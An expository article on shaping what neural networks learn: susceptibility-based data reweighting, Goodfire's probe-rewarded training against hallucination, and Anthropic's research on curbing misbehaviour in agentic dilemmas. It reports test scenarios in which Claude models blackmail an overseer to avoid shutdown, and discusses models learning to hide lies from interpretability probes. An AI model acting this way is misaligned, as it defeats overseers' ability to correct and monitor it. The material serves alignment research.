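### Encouraging or preventing a copying circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried their method on a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads, the components that take information from earlier words. They wanted to control induction, the ability to continue a repeated passage, which Howe could forecast in small networks. They measured how susceptible each head was to each token in a large sample of text, which gave 16 numbers per token. They used a standard method to split this table into pairs, each matching a pattern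 in the text with a pattern in the heads. The second-strongest pair linked tokens that continue a repeated sequence to the heads that copy them. According to the equation, changing the weight of those tokens should strengthen or weaken that circuit.

The researchers trained four new models at each of four settings, multiplying the weight of the strongest such tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4. With a multiplier of 0, the copying circuit hardly formed. With multipliers of 2 and 4, it formed earlier than normal. Ordinary models usually had one copying head and sometimes two, while models with a multiplier of 4 often had three. As a side effect, setting the weight to 0 somewhat changed how the heads responded to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words.

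Unsurprisingly, a model learns little about copying if training doesn't reward it. Anyone who knew about induction could have marked the repeated sequences by hand. Wang and Murfet instead found the right tokens from the susceptibilities, which is a useful check on the method before applying it to a case where the answer is harder to guess.

### Choosing between two ways to check brackets

Their other experiment was such a case. Small transformers had to decide whether the brackets in a string are correctly nested, as in (()) but not ))((. One rule, which Wang and Murfet call Nested, is to check that every closing bracket has an earlier partner. A cruder rule, Equal-Count, is to check only that there are as many opening as closing brackets. The training data left out strings such as ))((, on which the two rules disagree, so a network could get a perfect score with either. Victoria Li and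 colleagues had already found that some networks learn one rule and some the other. Testing a network on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because a network that uses Nested gets nearly all of them right and one that uses Equal-Count gets nearly all of them wrong.

Since both rules have zero training error, something else must determine which one a network learns. Wang and Murfet use a measure called the local learning coefficient, λ. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose error is within ε of the minimum. Then, for very small ε,

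λ = −log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)].

For example, if the error is w₁² + w₂², the acceptable settings of the two weights form a disc of area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ = 1. If w₂ has no effect on the error, the acceptable settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. Halving ε then divides the area only by √2, so λ = 0.5. A low λ means many changes to the weights increase the error only slightly.

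In Bayesian statistics, when two solutions have the same error, the one with the lower λ is more probable. The odds in its favour are roughly n to the power of the difference in λ, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, the odds are about 100 to 1. Some evidence supports the hypothesis that ordinary training also tends to find the solutions with higher Bayesian probability.

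To steer training towards Nested, an engineer should therefore raise λ for Equal-Count or lower it for Nested. Under simplifying assumptions, the patterning equation becomes

dh ∝ χ(Equal-Count) − χ(Nested),

so she should give more weight to examples that raise λ more for Equal-Count than for Nested. Wang and Murfet measured these differences in 30 trained networks and looked at the examples where they were largest. Two types stood out. "Almost nested" strings would be correct without an extra pair of closing brackets at the end, as in (()))). "Almost equal" strings have one pair too many of either kind, and closing brackets are ahead for most of their length, as in )())(). Both rules reject both types, so the labels on these examples say nothing about which rule is right.

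The researchers generated more strings of each type, added them to the training data and trained 100 networks on each version. They also measured λ in 15 of the original networks to see whether the new data had the intended effect.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the left-out strings | Intended effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | none | none |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 | Raise λ for Nested | λ rose for Nested and hardly changed for Equal-Count |
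| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 | Raise λ for Equal-Count | λ fell for both, but much more for Nested |

With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. Many people would have guessed the opposite, because a teacher might well show pupils near misses to help them understand nesting. This result is therefore better evidence for the method than the copying experiment.

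Wang and Murfet added the "almost equal" strings to make Equal-Count harder, but the strings made Nested easier instead. Either change favours Nested, so the accuracy still rose, and someone who looked only at the accuracy would have taken it as confirmation of the theory. Wang and Murfet suggest that the added data may have been too large a change for a linear equation. The effect was also weaker, with a mean accuracy of about a half, so an engineer who needed the Nested rule could not rely on getting it.

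The linear method also cannot produce a structure that none of the available data affects, however the data is re-weighted. Susceptibilities can change as a network learns, but in these experiments Wang and Murfet changed the data only once, before training began. They hope to adjust it continuously in future. To measure how to encourage or prevent the copying circuit or the two bracket rules, they first had to train ordinary networks in which these appeared. They add that estimating susceptibilities takes a lot of computation, and that nobody has yet connected their measurements of structure to behaviour that matters for safety.

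### Selecting what each example teaches

Patterning changes which examples a network learns from. The startup Goodfire wants to control what a network learns from each example, an approach it calls intentional design. Thomas McGrath's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (Goodfire, 2026) compares ordinary training to a control system without feedback, because engineers set up the training, let it run and see the result only at the end.

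In the essay's main example, a model trains on texts that solve simple maths problems in the style of a pirate. For each feature in a sparse dictionary, McGrath calculates how far the gradient points in that feature's direction, weights this by the feature's activity and averages over the text. The resulting list of what the model would learn includes maths and pirate talk, but also encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So". An engineer might want to keep the maths and discard the rest.

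Simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the data still reward pirate talk, so the model learns another way to represent it. McGrath concludes that engineers should avoid "fighting backprop", and reports that algorithms can select which lessons the model learns. Goodfire has so far used its techniques to control fairly simple behaviours and rewire small circuits.

The most substantial result in the essay concerns hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. Goodfire trained a probe, a small classifier that detects hallucinations from a model's internal activity, and used its output as the reward in reinforcement learning. This risks teaching the model to hide hallucinations from the probe instead of avoiding them, so Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model that read the text but did not learn. The model being trained could then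 no longer earn rewards by changing its own internal activity, although it could still have learned to write falsehoods that the probe missed in the frozen copy. According to McGrath, the method removed hallucinations well and kept working over billions of tokens of training. Afterwards, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own activity.

McGrath also argues that intentional design is compatible with Sutton's bitter lesson, because people would only choose which lessons the network learns from the data, not write their own knowledge into it. But someone has to decide which lessons are bad, and emergent misalignment suggests that bad lessons can be hard to recognise from the examples. McGrath imagines giving the task to a language model, which would check every example against a written constitution. This would make the choice feasible at scale, but people would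 have to trust the model's judgement.

### Whether training on a signal spoils it as a test

Amodei and others want to use interpretability as an independent test of finished models. If engineers also use it during training, it may no longer work as a test, much as an exam becomes useless once pupils have practised on its questions.

Suppose a model tells 1,000 lies and a probe detects 900 of them. Engineers then train the model until the probe detects none. In the best case, the 900 lies are gone and the model is much more honest, but the other 100 remain and the probe cannot detect them. In the worst case, the model still tells all 1,000 lies and has learned to hide them from the probe.

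McGrath accepts that this tension is real and proposes using some interpretability methods for training and others for testing. The two tasks suit different methods anyway, because a method used in training runs constantly and so must use little compute, while a test before release can be slow and thorough. In the example above, a second probe that also misses 10% of lies, but independently of the first, would find about 90 of the remaining 100.

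However, if the second probe misses the same lies as the first, it will find none. McGrath concedes that the most successful methods so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, which limits how independent they can be. He hopes that more flexible methods, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length, will be independent enough. He calls all these solutions hypothetical and says they need extensive testing before anyone uses them on a frontier model. The hallucination result shows that a signal can survive being trained on, but it covers only one behaviour and one probe. Assuming the same for deception would be risky, since a hidden failure there would matter more.

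### Steering with data alone

Ordinary behavioural tests have the same weakness, as Anthropic found when it tried to train bad behaviour out of its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional dilemmas in which a model acts on its own. In one, the model is about to be shut down and learns from emails that the man in charge is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour in three such tests after different kinds of further training.

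| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better explanations of its reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone taught the model surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the test. It learned much more when the answers discussed the ethical reasons. Examples in which the AI helped a user think through a dilemma were the least similar to the test, but they worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas the AI faced itself. The quality of the advice also mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude had rewritten each piece to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why. Without this step, the rate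 of misbehaviour was 19%.

The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated audit, where direct training on test-like dilemmas had brought little improvement. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and it almost never blackmails anyone in the test, but it misbehaves far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

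They think the original problem arose because Claude's safety training consisted mostly of conversations, with hardly any cases in which it acted on its own, so in unfamiliar situations the model relied on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one of the tests when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers therefore trained experimental models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

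Like the explanation of emergent misalignment by personas, this account treats the character that the model adopts as the important variable. A character is a much coarser description than a circuit. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide further support. They trained two models on documents that described different intended values, then gave both the same alignment training, and the models adopted different values. An engineer can apparently use such knowledge to choose better data without being able to trace the network's computations.

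But the idea of a character is still a rough guide. Kutasov and colleagues' models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, so they had not fully taken on the character they were taught. The researchers also don't know why documents worked better than conversations for teaching the constitution.

Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, was less encouraging that December. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often affected only a narrow range of its behaviour. This is compatible with the earlier results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the most obvious training data generalised badly and arrived at better data by trying many variants. They note that their audits covered a limited set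 of failures.

A few thousand bad examples can change a model broadly, while good examples often fail to. Perhaps the bad examples only have to bring out a character that the model has already learned from many stories, whereas hardly any existing text describes the character Anthropic wants. This would fit the finding that 120 good examples quickly repaired misaligned models, since those models had been trained to behave well before they became misaligned. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Lindsey's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully reverse-engineering networks and now aims, among other things, to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

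Trial and error can also be automated. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model with it for about half an hour, looked at the test scores and tried again. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help. So a search with good tests can find training data that generalises, even if nobody knows in advance why it will. However, the agents worked only on failures that already had public tests, and nobody had a test for emergent misalignment before Betley's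 team discovered it.
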